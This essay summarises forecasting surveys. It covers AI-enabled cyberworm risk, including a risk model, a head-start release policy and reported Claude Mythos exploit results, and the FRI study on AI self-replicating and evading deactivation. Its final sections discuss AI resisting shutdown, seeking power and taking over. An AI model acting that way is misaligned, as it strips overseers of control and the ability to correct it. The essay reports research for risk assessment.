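For their GovAI report, Halstead and Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to collect estimates of the risk from cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. They invited 33 people and paid participants an average of about $700 each. Thirteen superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts answered the first wave in July and August 2025. The second wave, in December and January, included 13 superforecasters and four cybersecurity experts. The main results come from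 the first wave because the second asked only about attackers' abilities and willingness to attack.

The survey compared a world with no further AI progress to one that met a condition called "Elite Exploit Uplift". An elite exploit, such as the one behind WannaCry and NotPetya, spreads without any action by the user, lets the attacker run code remotely with high privileges, and works against widely used software. The condition is that a study at the end of 2025 finds that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, to develop such an exploit within three months. By default, respondents were to assume that the AI models were open-weight and had no safeguards.

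| Median estimate for 2026 | Group | No further AI progress | Elite Exploit Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage | Experts | about 12% | 41% |
| | Superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms | Experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| | Superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The starting points of 12 per cent for experts and 5 per cent for superforecasters are calculated from the reported increases, which were 3.5-fold and threefold respectively. NotPetya is the only worm since 2009 that plausibly caused $10 billion in damage, and one such attack in 17 years is a rate of about 6 per cent a year. The superforecasters' starting point is close to that rate, and the experts' is twice that rate.

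Expected damage rose two- to fivefold, but Halstead and Righetti find the starting figures implausible. WannaCry and NotPetya imply damage on the order of $1 billion a year, about a tenth of what respondents expected even without better AI. The gap may be partly due to small probabilities of enormous losses, which can greatly raise an average. The median respondent in each group put the chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion at around 0.1 per cent, which alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion a year. No one can check a probability that small against 17 years of history. The proportional increase is probably more reliable than the dollar amounts, since someone who overestimates the damage is likely to do so in both scenarios.

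Halstead and Righetti also built a risk model for the first major worm attack. It divides attackers into five classes, from unskilled hackers to the most capable states. For each class i, it multiplies the chance cᵢ that its members could launch such a worm by the chance wᵢ that at least one of them would be willing to:

P(attack in a year) = 1 − ∏(1 − cᵢwᵢ)

The expected loss is this probability multiplied by the damage. Suppose the only two classes of attacker are states and lone hackers. States are certain to have the ability and 5 per cent likely to be willing. Lone hackers are 2 per cent likely to have the ability and 90 per cent likely to be willing. The chance of an attack is then 6.7 per cent. If AI raises the hackers' chance of having the ability from 2 to 25 per cent, the chance of an attack rises to 26 per cent. With damage of $20 billion per attack, the expected annual loss rises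 from $1.3 billion to $5.3 billion.

These numbers are invented, but they show why respondents worried about moderately skilled hackers, who are numerous and less restrained than states. Respondents also thought these hackers were more likely to cause enormous damage by accident. With the real estimates, the extra loss in the model was roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, but the groups disagreed substantially about which attackers would cause it.

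The model contains no separate term for incident response. Halstead and Righetti set the damage per attack themselves, at $1 billion to $150 billion for the survey groups' estimates, and assumed that the new AI capability did not benefit defenders. Respondents therefore did not estimate the reduction in losses from faster detection or repair. Measuring confidence in recovery would require survey questions such as how likely a hospital is to have its systems working again within 30 days of such an attack, and how much of its data it would permanently lose.

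### A four-month head start for defenders

The survey did ask about one measure to help defenders. A developer would first give an unrestricted model to Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted groups of researchers who hunt for flaws, and give the public a version with safeguards against writing exploits. After four months, it would release the unrestricted model with open weights.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought this would make a $10 billion worm less likely than releasing the unrestricted model immediately. But respondents disagreed widely about how much difference it would make, and some expected little. Several thought four months was too short, because defenders have a huge amount of software to protect and may find more flaws than they can fix. They would then have to guess which ones attackers would use. Others pointed out that attackers could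 keep using the open-weight model for years after its release.

Halstead and Righetti's own analysis gives another reason for doubt. They expect defenders to start benefiting from AI-tested software about 6 to 12 months after the tools become available, as new versions replace old ones. A four-month head start would end before then.

Four months may still be enough to patch software that updates itself. Halstead and Righetti cite a Microsoft estimate that owners install 80 to 90 per cent of Windows patches within a month. If the early testers found the worst flaws in Windows, most users would probably be protected before the model's release. The policy would help much less with machines that don't update themselves.

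Respondents also considered keeping the model on its developer's servers, with safeguards against misuse. They expected this to stop mainly less skilled hackers. More capable attackers might get around the safeguards, or steal the model and sell exploits made with it. The restrictions would also make the model less useful to many defenders.

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos in 2026 resembled the head-start policy, except that Anthropic set no date for an open-weight release. It first gave the model to roughly 150 vetted organisations through Project Glasswing, compared with the seven in the survey.

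### Forecasts made before Mythos

Respondents gave their answers before Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts on a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. Mythos produced 181 on the same flaws. It also wrote working demonstration attacks for 18 of 21 recent flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release.

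These are Anthropic's own results, and they came from expert teams with large computing budgets rather than moderately skilled hackers. No single exploit met the full definition of an elite exploit. Even so, Halstead and Righetti find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, would meet the survey's condition.

The median expert had expected that to happen in 2031 or 2032, and the median superforecaster in 2029 or 2030. The report's summary gives the earlier years and its main text gives the later ones. Halstead and Righetti now call those forecasts conservative. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best models, as the UK AI Security Institute estimates, an open-weight model comparable to the Mythos preview could appear between August and November 2026.

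Mythos mainly affects how soon the condition might be met. The estimate that the risk would triple once it is met could still be right, though it would be fragile even without Mythos. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report. Respondents could not discuss their answers with one another, and nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition is not met.

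The survey also covered only people using AI to attack. Researchers could add a rogue AI to the risk model as another class of attacker, but estimates of how willing people are to release a worm are a poor guide to how willing the AI would be.

### Whether AI could resist being shut down

Another Forecasting Research Institute project dealt more directly with an AI that resists removal. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023. All the worried participants were experts in a relevant field, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks of reading, forecasting and debating, the median worried participant spent 31 hours on the project and the median sceptic spent 80.

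One question was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar organisation would conclude that leading AI models could do three things: devise effective ways to replicate by themselves, acquire resources, and evade deactivation "in the wild". The median worried participant gave this a 25 per cent chance, and the median sceptic 1 per cent. When participants had only about ten minutes for a nearly identical question, the worried group's median was 40 per cent and the sceptics' was again 1 per cent.

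The worried group also saw a 30 per cent chance that by 2030 developers would try to disable or destroy one of their own expensive AI systems because it had sought power. The sceptics put the chance at 5 per cent. These forecasts did not cover whether an attempt would succeed.

The groups differed even more over what would follow. By the end of the project, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. The sceptics' median would rise to only 1 per cent if evaluators found that AI could replicate and evade deactivation.

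That is a much weaker claim than saying people would regain control, because Rosenberg and colleagues counted only human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years as an existential catastrophe. A permanent AI takeover that left most people alive would not qualify.

The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably explains little of the gap. They disagreed about how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, how well society would respond to the danger, and when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future. The median worried participant expected this by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. People would have about two decades to practise containing weaker systems on the worried group's timetable, and centuries on the sceptics'.

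Rosenberg and colleagues deliberately recruited people who disagreed strongly, so the medians don't represent expert opinion in general. The question about evading deactivation was one of the best they found for reducing the disagreement, but they calculated that knowing the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5 per cent, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. The sceptics were almost certain the answer would be no, and a no would barely lower the worried group's median estimate of catastrophe, which would still be about 23 per cent.

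The self-replication tests of 2026 make the sceptics' forecast of 1 per cent by 2030 look too low, though evidence for the third ability is still missing. The question also doesn't specify how determined the people trying to deactivate the AI must be. An AI that eluded one hosting company's fraud team for a month might count as evading deactivation, but it would be far easier to remove than one that survived a coordinated search by several governments.
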